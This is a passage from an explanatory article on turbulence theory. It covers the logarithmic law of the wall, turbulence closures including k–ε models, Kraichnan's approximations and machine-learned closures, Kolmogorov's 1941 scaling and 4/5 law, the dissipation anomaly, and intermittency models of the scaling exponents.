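where B is about 5 for a smooth wall. This is the logarithmic law, or law of the wall. The mixing length isn't essential to it. If neither the viscosity nor the width of the pipe matters in this region, u_τ/y is the only combination of the remaining quantities with the right units for the slope. Either way the argument gives the form of the law but not the value of κ.

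The logarithmic law holds only in a layer that starts around 30ν/u_τ from the wall and ends at roughly a tenth to a fifth of the pipe's radius. In the 2-centimetre pipe with water at 0.5 metres per second, the measured pressure drop of 200 pascals per metre makes u_τ about 0.03 metres per second, so the layer starts about 1 millimetre from the wall and ends at most 2 millimetres from it. The friction Reynolds number, u_τ times the radius divided by ν, indicates how much room the layer has, and is about 320 here. *The universality of the law of the wall* (Heinz, 2024) estimates from its own velocity formula that a strictly logarithmic layer requires a friction Reynolds number of about 20,000 in a flat channel (with half the channel's height in place of the radius), 63,000 in a pipe, and 80,000 along a flat plate.

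At high Reynolds numbers the law describes measured profiles well enough that engineers build it into their software, but researchers disagree about whether κ is the same in every flow. For decades most people used 0.41, which "almost acquired the aura of a fundamental physical constant", according to *Revisiting the quest for a universal log-law* (2017). Heinz fits pipes, channels and flat plates with 0.40. Paolo Luchini prefers 0.392, also for all three. Peter Monkewitz and Hassan Nagib find 0.433 in pipes, 0.417 in channels and 0.384 on flat plates. As the distance from the wall grows a thousandfold, the velocity rises by 18u_τ with the lowest of these values and 16u_τ with the highest.

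Luchini's formula is rather similar to Monkewitz and Nagib's. In a pipe, the friction between layers falls steadily from the wall to zero at the centre, so it is never quite constant, and both formulas add a term to the logarithm that grows in proportion to the distance from the wall. The researchers disagree about whether this term accounts for all the differences between flows or κ must also vary. Over the range that experiments cover, the two effects are hard to tell apart. Heinz objects that Monkewitz and Nagib's formula allows physically impossible stresses, but he is defending a rival formula. *On the difficulty of determining Kármán "constants" from direct numerical simulations* (2024) states that after nearly a century, researchers still do not agree on the value of κ or on whether it is universal.

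Some evidence also counts against the derivation. *Reconsiderations about inner layer of wall-bounded flows* (2025) finds that, at a friction Reynolds number of about 12,000, the region where the profile is most nearly logarithmic does not coincide with the region where the stress is nearly constant. *Revisiting the mixing length scaling in pressure-gradient turbulent boundary layers* (2026) reports that when the pressure changes along a wall, as it does over a wing, the logarithmic profile holds better than Prandtl's ℓ = κy. The law's success is therefore not good evidence for the mixing length. A minority of researchers reject the logarithm altogether. *Analysis of Experimental Investigations of Self-Similar Intermediate Structures in Zero-Pressure Boundary Layers* replaces it with a power law that changes with the Reynolds number.

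### More equations, more constants

A mixing length has to be chosen afresh for each shape of flow, which is no help with a new one. In 1942 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed computing the speed and size of the eddies from equations of their own. Launder notes that few people saw the paper in wartime and that nobody could test the idea properly without computers. The version that caught on in the early 1970s, the k–ε model, follows the energy of the fluctuations, k, and the rate ε at which it turns into heat:

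ν_T = 0.09k²/ε

rate of change of k = P − ε + spreading

rate of change of ε = (ε/k)(1.44P − 1.92ε) + spreading

P is the energy the eddies take from the mean flow, which equals Reynolds's exchange term divided by the density. Two more constants, 1.0 and 1.3, set how fast k and ε spread through the fluid.

The equation for k is Reynolds's own energy budget with an approximation for the spreading. The equation for ε has a much weaker basis. Modellers gave it the same general form as the k equation and adjusted its constants to match measurements. When nothing supplies energy to the turbulence, the constant 1.92 makes k fall as time to the power −1.09, roughly as it does behind a grid in a wind tunnel. The constants also have to reproduce the logarithmic law. Near a wall the model gives κ² = 1.3 × √0.09 × (1.92 − 1.44), so κ = 0.43, a value the modellers in effect set themselves when they chose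 the constants. Constants that suit a flat jet don't suit a round one, and early users had to change two of them.

All of this still relies on Boussinesq's assumption that the turbulent stresses align with the mean rate of strain. Julius Rotta removed that assumption in 1951 by keeping the equations for the six stresses and approximating the triple averages and pressure terms in them. Launder describes this as the most elaborate approach that most people consider worthwhile. Rotta's approach moves the guesswork from the stresses to quantities that are harder to measure.

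Large-eddy simulation instead divides the problem by eddy size. The computer follows every eddy larger than its grid spacing Δ, and the modeller supplies only the effect of the smaller ones. Averaging over a grid cell leaves a stress behind, as Reynolds's averaging did. Joseph Smagorinsky's 1963 model, still a common choice, is an eddy viscosity with a mixing length of CΔ, where C is a fitted number between about 0.1 and 0.2. Modellers hope that small eddies are similar enough in every flow for a crude model to do little harm. This is usually reasonable away from walls. Close to a wall, even the important eddies are small, so the simulation needs either a very fine grid or another model, often the logarithmic law. The method also takes far more computation than the averaged equations because it must follow a three-dimensional flow through time.

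### Closures without fitted constants

Physicists wanted to derive a closure from the equations, with no adjustable parameters. They mostly worked on the simplest case, turbulence that is statistically the same everywhere and in every direction. The unknown in this case is the energy spectrum, the amount of energy at each wavenumber (2π divided by the wavelength, so large wavenumbers mean small eddies).

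The quasi-normal approximation, which Mikhail Millionshchikov introduced in 1941, cuts the chain at the fourth order. If four fluctuations a, b, c and d followed a normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics, then

⟨abcd⟩ = ⟨ab⟩⟨cd⟩ + ⟨ac⟩⟨bd⟩ + ⟨ad⟩⟨bc⟩

Putting this into the equations for the triple averages gives as many equations as unknowns. One can't assume that the whole distribution is normal, because then the triple averages would be zero, and so would the transfer of energy between eddies of different sizes.

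The approximation fails even though it looks mild, as Eyink and Frisch (2010) describe in *Robert H. Kraichnan*. Kraichnan, an American physicist, pointed out in 1957 that closures of this kind need not correspond to any possible set of random velocities. In 1963 Yoshimitsu Ogura computed a case in which the energy at some wavenumbers became negative, which is impossible because energy is an average of squares. The formula omits the part of the fourth-order average that limits the growth of the triple averages in real turbulence. Without it, the triple averages grow too large and keep draining energy from eddies that have none left.

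In 1958 and 1959, Kraichnan published an alternative, the direct interaction approximation. Its unknowns are the usual correlations between velocities at two times and a response function, which is the average change in the velocity after a tiny push at an earlier moment. Two coupled equations determine both, with no adjustable constants. Kraichnan showed that these equations are exact for a different system, a large number of copies of the fluid linked by random coefficients, so they can't produce negative energies.

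The result was still wrong for real fluids. It gave a spectrum that falls as the wavenumber to the power −3/2, while Kolmogorov's 1941 theory gives −5/3. Over a thousandfold range of eddy sizes, the two spectra differ by a factor of about three. *Critical dimension for hydrodynamic turbulence* (2024) states that experiments and simulations rule out −3/2.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. In closures of this family, eddies of size ℓ and speed u_ℓ pass energy to smaller ones at a rate of about

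ε ≈ θu_ℓ⁴/ℓ²

where θ is the time for which eddies of similar size act on one another, and the spectrum is about u_ℓ²ℓ at wavenumber 1/ℓ. In Kraichnan's equations θ is about ℓ/v₀, where v₀ is the typical velocity of the whole turbulent flow. Then u_ℓ² grows as ℓ^(1/2), and the spectrum has the exponent −3/2. But ℓ/v₀ is only the time the large eddies take to carry a small one past a fixed point. A small eddy isn't much altered by the ride, just as coffee in a cup on a smoothly moving train is not. With θ = ℓ/u_ℓ, the time the eddy takes to turn over, u_ℓ² grows as ℓ^(2/3) and the exponent is −5/3.

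Kraichnan identified the fault in 1964. Adding the same random velocity to all of the fluid should not affect the small eddies, but in his equations it raises v₀ and changes the spectrum. Replacing v₀ with u_ℓ is a quick fix, but it adds one adjustable constant. Kraichnan instead rebuilt the theory around velocities measured along the path of each bit of fluid. Without any fitting, this version gives the −5/3 spectrum and predicts a constant of 1.77 in front of it. Eyink and Frisch put the measured constant at 1.58. However, the theory overestimated how fast two drifting particles separate by a factor of ten, and it leaves out intermittency, the tendency of intense small-scale motion to cluster in rare places.

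The original approximation is good at predicting how long the velocity stays correlated with its earlier values. Kohler and Fuchs (2026), in *Fluctuation–dissipation relations in isotropic turbulence from Kraichnan's fully resolved DIA closure*, solved it numerically for steadily stirred turbulence without further simplification. The correlation times agreed with direct simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations for eddies well above the smallest sizes. This makes sense because large eddies carry small ones past a fixed point, which scrambles the velocity measured there. The approximation goes wrong by letting the same time control the flow of energy.

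### How good are the models engineers use?

Industrial designers use little of this theory. Averaged equations with an eddy viscosity "remain the mainstay of iterative industrial design workflows", according to *Realizability-Constrained Machine Learning for Turbulence Closures in Wake Flows* (2026), because they need little computation and are easy to use. They work well for flow that stays attached to a smooth surface, which is similar to the flows used to set their constants. They are much less reliable where flow separates from a surface, as it does behind a hill or a car. In a straight square duct, real turbulence drives a weak circulation into the corners, which models that assume Boussinesq's alignment can't produce.

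For about ten years researchers have tried to learn better closures from detailed simulations, but they had no common test until *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced one. Entrants predict the mean velocity over four differently shaped rows of hills, in three rectangular ducts and over a wall-mounted hump designed by NASA, none of which they may use for training. In March 2026 the best of the first three entries had an average error of 6 per cent of the mean speed, and the worst about 8 per cent. These are respectable results, but the test flows are all simple, and an average over a whole flow can hide large errors where the flow separates from the surface. The leaderboard also has no entry for an uncorrected standard model, so we can't tell from the scores how much the learning helped.

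Learned closures often fail on flows unlike those they were trained on. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) attributes this to the shortage of good data covering every kind of flow, and to the relation between stress and mean flow, which differs from one kind of flow to another and can change abruptly. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026) compares several closures trained on flow in a duct and applied to flow over hills without retraining. Three had errors ten to a hundred times larger than those of the ordinary model they were meant to improve. A fourth cut that model's error by a factor of 4.6, and on the shapes where a comparison was possible, it did as well as a version trained on hills. Its network only adjusts coefficients in a formula for the stresses that physicists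 had already derived from the equations.

Large-eddy simulation has a similar difficulty with changes in the Reynolds number. The learned closures in *Approaching the optimal closure* (2026) predicted the pattern of the small-scale stresses about equally well at every Reynolds number tested. Outside the training range, however, the modelled stresses removed too much energy at low Reynolds numbers and too little at high ones, until the researchers supplied the Reynolds number as an extra input.

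Building symmetry into the network also seems to help. If a flow is rotated, its stresses should rotate with it, but an ordinary neural network has to learn this from examples. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, built this rule into a network that fills in the fine detail of a coarse velocity field, a task related to closure. The network outperformed an ordinary one with seven times as many parameters, including on a flow at five times the Reynolds number of the training data.

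## What did Kolmogorov's 1941 theory predict, and how well does it hold?

In 1941 Kolmogorov predicted some averages of turbulence without closing the averaged equations. He assumed that small eddies depend very little on how the flow began, and worked out from units alone how their speed depends on their size. For the simplest averages, the resulting exponents agree with measurements to within a few per cent. He also derived the 4/5 law from the Navier–Stokes equations themselves.

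### From Richardson's whirls to Kolmogorov's hypotheses

Kolmogorov's theory builds on the energy cascade, which the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described in verse, without numbers, in 1922: "Big whirls have little whirls that feed on their velocity". Whatever drives the flow, such as a stirrer, a pressure difference or a moving lorry, gives energy to large eddies. These are unstable and pass their energy to smaller eddies, which pass it to still smaller ones. Each eddy has a Reynolds number based on its speed and size, and this number falls at every step. Once it is near 1, friction turns the energy into heat.

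In 1935 G. I. Taylor proposed a simple flow on which to build a theory, isotropic turbulence, whose statistics are the same in every direction. Air that has just passed through a grid of bars in a wind tunnel comes close to it. In such a flow, a single slope gives the whole dissipation rate,

ε = 15ν⟨(∂u/∂x)²⟩

so one probe that measures one component of velocity is enough. Most flows aren't isotropic, however. The largest eddies in a pipe or behind a lorry take their shape and direction from their surroundings.

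Kolmogorov therefore assumed isotropy only for small eddies. In Kolmogorov's *The Local Structure of Turbulence in Incompressible Viscous Fluid*, which appeared in Russian in 1941 and was reissued in English in 1991, he considered the difference in velocity between two nearby points. A large eddy carries both points along together, so it hardly affects the difference. He then made three assumptions about flows at very high Reynolds numbers:

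- At distances far below the size of the largest eddies, and away from walls, the statistics of velocity differences are the same at every place and moment and in every direction. He called this local isotropy.
- These statistics depend on only two quantities, the dissipation rate ε and the viscosity ν.
- At distances far above the size of the smallest eddies, they depend on ε alone.

His reason was that if each step of the cascade is chaotic, a few steps should erase the direction and shape of the large eddies, leaving only the rate at which energy arrives from larger eddies. Kolmogorov put this argument in a footnote and acknowledged that local isotropy, stated so generally, "cannot be rigorously proved". None of the three assumptions comes from the equations. The equations also don't guarantee that ε stays above zero as the viscosity becomes very small, which the theory needs. *Large Fluctuations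 in Stochastic Models of Turbulence* (2020) notes that Frisch made this an explicit hypothesis when he restated the theory in 1991.

### Predictions from units alone

The dissipation rate is energy per unit mass and time, so its units are m²/s³. Those of viscosity are m²/s. Only one combination of the two is a length. Dividing ν³ (m⁶/s³) by ε leaves m⁴, so

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

The only length that can be formed from the kinematic viscosity ν and the energy dissipation rate per unit mass ε is the Kolmogorov length, η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), and the only speed is (νε)^(1/4). An eddy with this size and speed has a Reynolds number of exactly 1, which is why η marks the bottom of the cascade.

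Between η and the largest eddies lies the inertial range, where by assumption only ε matters. Let δu be the difference in velocity across a distance r, measured along the line between the two points. The average of its square has units of m²/s², and must be a number times ε^a r^b. Matching the seconds gives 3a = 2, and matching the metres gives 2a + b = 2, so a and b are both 2/3:

⟨(δu)²⟩ = C(εr)^(2/3)

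This is the 2/3 law, which implies that points eight times further apart have a typical velocity difference twice as large. The same reasoning shows that the average of the p-th power of the velocity difference is proportional to (εr)^(p/3), so the theory predicts that every exponent ζ_p equals p/3.

The energy spectrum E(k) is energy per unit mass and unit wavenumber, with units of m³/s², and k has units of 1/m. Matching units again gives

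E(k) = C_K ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

Alexander Obukhov, a younger colleague of Kolmogorov's, independently reached an equivalent result in 1941 by working out how energy is distributed across the spectrum. Dimensional analysis can't determine the constants C and C_K. Measurements put C at about 2, and Kraichnan later tried to calculate C_K.

Suppose someone stirs a tank of water so that the large eddies are 8 centimetres across and move at 0.2 metres per second. Taylor's estimate is that large eddies lose much of their energy in about the time they take to turn over. Their energy per unit mass is around U² and the turnover time is L/U, so

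ε ≈ U³/L = 0.2³/0.08 = 0.1 m²/s³

This is 0.1 watts per kilogram, which would warm the water by less than a tenth of a degree in an hour. The Reynolds number is 0.2 × 0.08/10⁻⁶ = 16,000, and the smallest eddies measure (10⁻¹⁸/0.1)^(1/4) metres, or about 0.06 millimetres. The large eddies turn over in 0.4 seconds and the smallest in about 0.003 seconds.

The ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest is Re^(3/4), about 1,400 here. Even so, almost no inertial range is left, because viscosity has some effect up to about 100η, or 6 millimetres, and the large eddies have some effect down to about a tenth of their own size, or 8 millimetres. A good test of the theory therefore requires a much higher Reynolds number than a kitchen or an ordinary laboratory can provide.

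### The 4/5 law

In a second paper of 1941, Kolmogorov's *Dissipation of Energy in the Locally Isotropic Turbulence*, he went back to the equations. One can multiply the momentum equation at one point by the velocity at another and average the result. In isotropic turbulence the pressure terms cancel, and what remains links the average square of δu to its average cube. If the turbulence is also statistically steady and the stirring acts only on large eddies, then

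⟨(δu)³⟩ = −(4/5)εr + 6ν d⟨(δu)²⟩/dr

This is a case of the closure problem, with one equation for two unknown averages. But the unknown square appears only in the viscous term, which fades as r increases. If the 2/3 law is roughly right, the viscous term is about 2 per cent of the other at r = 100η. Without it,

⟨(δu)³⟩ = −(4/5)εr

This law gives both the exponent and the constant, without any fitting. As Saddoughi points out in *Local isotropy in high Reynolds number turbulent shear flows*, Kolmogorov did not need his similarity assumptions to derive it. The average cube is negative because large differences in which the two bits of fluid approach each other outweigh those in which they separate. The sign would change if a film of the flow were run backwards. In three dimensions, the negative sign corresponds to energy passing from large eddies to small ones.

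The derivation still relies on isotropy, steadiness and the viscous term becoming negligible. Mathematicians have only recently begun to make it rigorous. *A sufficient condition for the Kolmogorov 4/5 law for stationary martingale solutions* (2018) proves the law for randomly stirred fluid, provided the dissipation does not fall too fast as the viscosity decreases. *Kolmogorov 4/5 law for the forced 3D Navier–Stokes equations* (2023) proves a version for particular solutions driven by specially designed forces, and states that no rigorous example was known before.

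The law fixes only one exponent, ζ₃ = 1. Kolmogorov used it to recover the 2/3 law by making another plausible assumption, that the skewness, ⟨(δu)³⟩ divided by ⟨(δu)²⟩^(3/2), is the same at every distance in the inertial range.

### Tests in the sea, in wind tunnels and on computers

Kolmogorov compared his theory with measurements that Hugh Dryden and colleagues had made in 1937 of turbulence behind grids of three sizes in an American wind tunnel. If the 2/3 law holds in an incompressible flow, the mean square velocity difference between two points must be 4/3 as large perpendicular to the line joining them as along it. Dryden's corrected measurements gave a ratio of 1.28, which Kolmogorov thought close enough given their accuracy.

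Grant, Stewart and Moilliet (1962) reported the first convincing test in *Turbulence spectra from a tidal channel*. They lowered a heated film from a ship into a channel where the tide produced a Reynolds number of about 10⁸. Moving water cools the film, so the electric current needed to keep it hot gives the water's speed. The largest eddies moved the ship, which ruined any measurement of them, but the smaller ones could be measured clearly. They found a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3) over several factors of ten in the wavenumber k.

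Wind tunnels offer steadier conditions. In the early 1990s, Saddoughi and Srinivas Veeravalli put fine hot wires in the metre-thick layer of slowed air along the ceiling of NASA's largest tunnel, 80 feet high and 120 feet wide. Researchers usually describe such flows by the Taylor-scale Reynolds number, R_λ, which grows roughly as the square root of the ordinary one. In the stirred tank it would be about 500. In the tunnel, at an air speed of 50 metres per second, it was about 1,500, and the spectrum followed the −5/3 law over about a factor of 100 in wavenumber.

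Saddoughi also plotted these results with spectra from wakes, jets, pipes, grids and the tidal channel, measuring every length in units of η and every speed in units of (νε)^(1/4). The spectra lie on a single curve at small scales and depart from it only at large scales. Those with the highest Reynolds numbers follow the curve over the widest range of scales. This supports the assumption that only ε and ν affect small eddies, and in a way it is stronger evidence than the exponent, because the flows otherwise have so little in common.

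A slightly wrong slope is hard to see on logarithmic axes, though, so a straight line there is a weak test. A stricter test is to calculate the local exponent, the slope at each distance, which should stay at 2/3 throughout the inertial range. Küchler, Bodenschatz and Bewley (2020), in *Scaling in Decaying Turbulence at High Reynolds Numbers*, calculated it for flow in a tunnel in Göttingen filled with sulphur hexafluoride, a heavy gas that has a very low kinematic viscosity under pressure. A grid of separately controlled paddles stirred the gas. The smallest eddies were as little as a hundredth of a millimetre across, so the team used wires 0.03 millimetres long. They reached an R_λ of almost 6,000.

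The local exponent drifted by up to 0.2 across the inertial range. Above an R_λ of about 2,000 the curve stopped changing, so increasing R_λ further did not remove the drift. Küchler and colleagues attributed the drift to turbulence in the tunnel dying away downstream of the grid, whereas the theory assumes a steady state. After correcting for the decay with a model that itself assumes a power law, they obtained an exponent of 0.693 ± 0.003, compared with the predicted 0.667. Over a thousandfold range of distances, this difference amounts to about 20 per cent in ⟨(δu)²⟩.

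Küchler, Bewley and Bodenschatz separated two parts of Kolmogorov's prediction in a second paper, *Observation of Universality in Decaying Turbulence* (2021). Their data support a common statistical form that no longer depends on the Reynolds number, but that form is not the pure power law he predicted. They could measure only one component of velocity in one kind of tunnel, and data from jets suggest that the average cube of velocity differences depends more on the type of flow than the average square does.

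Simulations can keep the stirring constant, so the turbulence does not decay. The largest so far ran on the Frontier supercomputer. P. K. Yeung's team at Georgia Tech simulated the flow in a cube with 32,768 grid points along each side, 35 trillion in all, at an R_λ of 2,500, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026). A long run at that resolution would have taken years, so the team started from coarser simulations and refined them in short bursts. The −5/3 range widens as the Reynolds number rises. Multiplying the spectrum by k^(5/3) should make it flat in this range, but it still slopes down slightly and has a bump near the smallest eddies. *Study of Small-Scale Statistics of Large Reynolds Number Turbulence by Extreme-Scale Computation*, which used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, reports that an R_λ of about 2,000 may still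 be too low to test theories of these deviations.

The 4/5 law holds better. *Whither the Zeroth Law of Turbulence?* (Iyer, Drivas and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which −⟨(δu)³⟩/r matches (4/5)ε over a range of distances that widens with the Reynolds number, as the theory predicts.

### Does dissipation survive as viscosity vanishes?

The dissipation rate is the viscosity times the average square of the velocity gradients. If the gradients stayed the same, halving the viscosity would halve the dissipation, and in laminar flow it does. In turbulent flow, lower viscosity allows smaller eddies with steeper gradients, and these almost exactly make up for it. The dimensionless rate

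D = εL/U³

appears to approach a constant above zero as the Reynolds number rises. This is the dissipation anomaly, or zeroth law of turbulence. It's the reason one could estimate ε in the stirred tank without using the viscosity of water.

The word "anomaly" refers to the conflict with the Euler equations, whose smooth solutions conserve energy. *Circulation Statistics in Homogeneous and Isotropic Turbulence* (2023) explains it in terms of time reversal. Only the viscous term distinguishes a flow from the same flow run backwards. Turbulence keeps losing energy as that term shrinks, although one would expect the distinction to fade. The physicist Lars Onsager suggested in 1949 that, as viscosity approaches zero, the velocity becomes too rough for the usual proof of energy conservation to apply.

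Much of the evidence comes from everyday engineering. A lorry's drag coefficient hardly changes at high Reynolds numbers, so the power needed to push it through air at a given speed hardly depends on the air's viscosity. Iyer and colleagues also list measurements behind grids, in wakes and in jets. In flows along walls, whether D levels off depends on how rough the walls are. It levels off in pipes roughened with sand grains but keeps falling in smooth ones. By Blasius's friction law, a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number lowers D in a smooth pipe by a factor of 1.8, compared with ten for laminar flow. In fluid between rotating cylinders, D also levels off if the cylinders have ridges and falls if they are smooth.

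The simplest case, turbulence with no walls, is the one in dispute. *The "zeroth law" of turbulence* reports that D is of order one in both experiments and simulations once R_λ exceeds about 100. In the Frontier simulations, D falls a little until R_λ reaches about 1,500 and then stays slightly above 0.4. (If D were 0.45 instead of 1, the smallest eddies in the stirred tank would measure 0.07 millimetres instead of 0.06.) Oak Ridge National Laboratory counts this levelling off as support for the anomaly.

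Iyer and colleagues suspect instead that D keeps falling very slowly, roughly as Re^(−0.05). They rely on a theorem that D must eventually fall to zero if the average of |δu|³ grows as a power of r greater than 1 in the limit of infinite Reynolds number. This average ignores the sign of δu, unlike the one in the 4/5 law. In their simulations, the exponent rises with the Reynolds number and extrapolates to 1.066, with an uncertainty of 0.069, so it could still be 1, which would allow a true anomaly.

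The two results differ less than they seem to, because a decline of this kind would lower D by only about 5 per cent between an R_λ of 1,500 and 2,500. The teams also define L differently, as the size of the large eddies in the Frontier work and as half the width of the box in the other. The 4/5 law is compatible with both results because, as Iyer and colleagues explain, it holds as long as D falls more slowly than 1/Re. The difference hardly matters for engineering purposes, since with a decline as slow as Re^(−0.05), the Reynolds number would have to increase about a millionfold to halve D.

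### Where the exponent comes from

Matching units seems to produce 2/3 and −5/3 from almost nothing, but most of the work is done by the assumption that L, the size of the large eddies, doesn't matter. If it does, units also permit

⟨(δu)²⟩ = C(εr)^(2/3)(r/L)^μ

for any μ, because r/L has no units. The measured exponent of 0.693 corresponds to a μ of about 0.03. To derive the 2/3 law from the Navier–Stokes equations, someone would have to show that μ is zero, and to explain the measurements they would have to calculate its actual value.

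Frisch's version of the theory uses a symmetry argument instead of dimensional analysis. Without viscosity and outside forces, multiplying all lengths by λ, all velocities by λ^h and all times by λ^(1−h) changes every term in the momentum equation by the same factor, λ^(2h−1), so the equation still holds for any value of h. Eddies of size r and velocity u pass on energy at a rate of about u³/r, which changes by a factor of λ^(3h−1). If this rate is the same at every size, h must be 1/3, and ⟨(δu)²⟩ grows as r^(2/3). The equations allow a turbulent flow to have this symmetry but do not require it.

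An argument this general also leaves out a lot of physics. Kraichnan predicted in 1967 that in two dimensions energy would move from small eddies to larger ones, with the same −5/3 spectrum, and later experiments and simulations confirmed this. We therefore can't tell from the exponent alone which way the energy is moving. We also can't tell what the eddies look like or how they break up, and a very crude closure can reproduce the same exponent.

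Kolmogorov's theory is still the most successful theory of turbulence. From two measurable quantities, it predicts the size of the smallest eddies and approximately how energy is distributed among the others, in flows as different as a jet and a tidal channel. But *A Spectral Representation of a Weighted Random Vectorial Field* (2024) states that there is not yet a rigorous connection between the Navier–Stokes equations and theories of this kind. Apart from the 4/5 law, Kolmogorov's predictions follow from a good guess about what small eddies can depend on. The guess becomes less accurate for higher powers of the velocity difference, which give more weight to rare, violent events.

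## Why do measurements depart from Kolmogorov's theory?

Kolmogorov's 1941 theory uses a single dissipation rate ε for the whole flow. In real turbulence, friction turns energy into heat mainly in small, scattered regions. This unevenness is called intermittency. The exponent ζ_p describes how the average p-th power of the velocity difference between two points grows with the distance between them. Intermittency raises ζ_p slightly above the theory's value of p/3 at p = 2 and lowers it well below p/3 at high p. Several formulas describe the measured exponents well up to about p = 10, but nobody has derived the exponents from the Navier–Stokes equations.

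### Landau's objection

Landau raised the problem briefly in 1942. According to Eyink and Frisch, physicists now use a clearer version that Kraichnan gave in 1974. Suppose half of a fluid dissipates energy at twice the average rate and the other half dissipates none. The 2/3 law contains ε^(2/3), and its average is ½ × 2^(2/3) = 0.79 times the value for a fluid that dissipates evenly at the same average rate. The constant C in the law therefore depends on how uneven the dissipation is, so it can't be the same in every flow. The 4/5 law doesn't have this problem because it contains ε only to the first power.

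This kind of unevenness changes only the constants, but the exponents also change if the motion becomes more clustered at smaller scales, as another of Kraichnan's examples shows. If eddies of size r that were spread evenly through the fluid are gathered into half the volume, and their speed u is raised by a factor of √2, their total energy stays the same. But they pass energy on at a rate of about u³/r, which is now √2 times higher on average. Clustered eddies therefore need less energy to pass it on at a given average rate. If small eddies are more clustered than large ones, the spectrum must fall faster than k^(−5/3), which makes ζ₂ greater than 2/3.

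The first evidence came in 1949, when George Batchelor and Albert Townsend reported that velocity gradients in turbulence are spotty. Eyink and Frisch point out that these gradients come mostly from eddies near the bottom of the inertial range, where viscosity already matters, so the result did not show that Kolmogorov's theory fails within that range.

Far below the Kolmogorov length η, the motion would be spotty even if Kolmogorov's theory were exactly right. The energy there falls roughly as exp(−kη), and η depends weakly on ε. If ε doubles in some region, η shrinks by 16 per cent, and the energy at the wavenumber where kη was 20 rises by a factor of about 24.

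### Three ways to correct the exponents

In 1962 Obukhov and Kolmogorov replaced the single rate ε with ε_r, the dissipation averaged over a ball of radius r. Kolmogorov (1962), in *A refinement of previous hypotheses concerning the local structure of turbulence*, kept the old scaling but applied it locally, so that a velocity difference across a distance r is about (ε_r r)^(1/3). He also assumed that the logarithm of ε_r follows a normal distribution. A cascade makes this plausible. If each step multiplies the local dissipation by a random factor, the logarithm is a sum of many random terms, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The variance of the logarithm grows with the number of steps, as μ ln(L/r), which gives

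⟨ε_r^q⟩ ∝ (L/r)^(μq(q−1)/2)

Setting q = p/3 leads to the lognormal formula, which *A Mixed-Metric Two-Field Framework for Turbulence* (2026) states as

ζ_p = p/3 − μp(p − 3)/18

This model has one parameter to fit, μ. At p = 6 the formula reduces to ζ₆ = 2 − μ, so measuring ζ₆ is enough to determine μ. At p = 3 the correction disappears, as the 4/5 law requires. *The Kolmogorov 1962 theory a critical review part 1* (2021) notes that the derivation of the 4/5 law uses only averages over the whole flow, so the refinement does not change the law.

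With μ = 0.22, however, ζ_p reaches a maximum near p = 15 and then falls. This can't be right at very high Reynolds numbers, because the largest velocity differences would have to grow without limit as the two points came closer together. The error arises because sums of random terms approach a normal distribution near the middle, while high powers depend on the extremes. Kraichnan also objected that ε_r involves viscosity and so isn't really a property of the inertial range. He preferred the local flow of energy between scales, u³/r. Later experiments and simulations supported both versions.

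Giorgio Parisi and Uriel Frisch proposed a more general description in 1985, the multifractal model. In the 1941 theory, velocity differences scale as r^h with h = 1/3 everywhere, but Parisi and Frisch let h vary from place to place. The points with a given h form a set of dimension D(h), which would be 1 for a line and 2 for a surface but need not be a whole number. The chance of being within a distance r of this set is about (r/L)^(3−D(h)), so its contribution to the average p-th power is (r/L)^(ph+3−D(h)). At small r the smallest exponent dominates:

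ζ_p = min over h of [ph + 3 − D(h)]

As p rises, the minimum moves to smaller h, which corresponds to rougher and rarer places in the flow. The model does not specify D(h), so the whole curve must be fitted, and some curve will match any set of exponents that is concave in p. Buaria and Sreenivasan (2023), in *Saturation and multifractality of Lagrangian and Eulerian scaling exponents*, say multifractals have had considerable success but "lack any direct connection to Navier-Stokes equations".

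The p-model of 1987 is one simple choice. Each eddy passes 70 per cent of its energy to one half of its volume and 30 per cent to the other, and the 70 per cent is the only fitted number.

Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque fitted no numbers at all in 1994. They assumed that the most intense dissipation takes place along vortex filaments, thin threads of rapidly spinning fluid. A filament is a line, so the chance of finding one within a distance r falls as r². They took the dissipation around a filament to grow as r^(−2/3) at smaller r, and assumed a fixed rule relating each level of intensity to the next. The average dissipation must be the same at every scale, which determines the remaining constant. The result is

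ζ_p = p/9 + 2[1 − (2/3)^(p/3)]

These assumptions are reasonable guesses, and the result depends on them. If the intense regions were sheets instead of filaments, the same reasoning would give ζ₆ = 1.56 instead of 1.78.

### The measured exponents

The exponents for high powers of the velocity difference are hard to measure because they depend on rare events. When velocity differences are raised to the tenth power, one that is five times the typical size counts almost ten million times as much as a typical one. In 1984, Fabien Anselmet and colleagues published a widely used set of measurements from a jet and a duct. Simulations can now avoid some assumptions that such experiments need, such as treating the record from a fixed probe as a snapshot of the flow along a line.

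*Scaling exponents saturate in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence* (Iyer, Sreenivasan and Yeung, 2020) analysed simulations at Taylor-scale Reynolds numbers R_λ up to 1,300. It measured both longitudinal and transverse velocity differences between two points. The longitudinal difference uses the velocity component along the line between the points, and the transverse difference uses the components perpendicular to it.

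| | Numbers fitted | p = 2 | p = 6 | p = 10 | p = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov 1941 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Lognormal, μ = 0.22 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 2.48 | 2.68 |
| p-model | 1 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.01 |
| She–Leveque | 0 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.59 | 2.94 |
| Simulations, longitudinal | – | 0.72 | about 1.8 | – | 2.7 |
| Simulations, transverse | – | 0.72 | – | 2.1 | 2.1–2.2 |

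The 1941 theory is clearly wrong at high powers p. When the distance shrinks a hundredfold, the average tenth power of the velocity difference falls by a factor about 30 times smaller with She and Leveque's exponent than with Kolmogorov's. But the exponents from the three corrected formulas differ by only 0.01 at p = 6, although the formulas rest on very different assumptions about the flow, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one mechanism. At p = 12 the lognormal model comes closest to the longitudinal simulations, even though it must fail at still higher powers.

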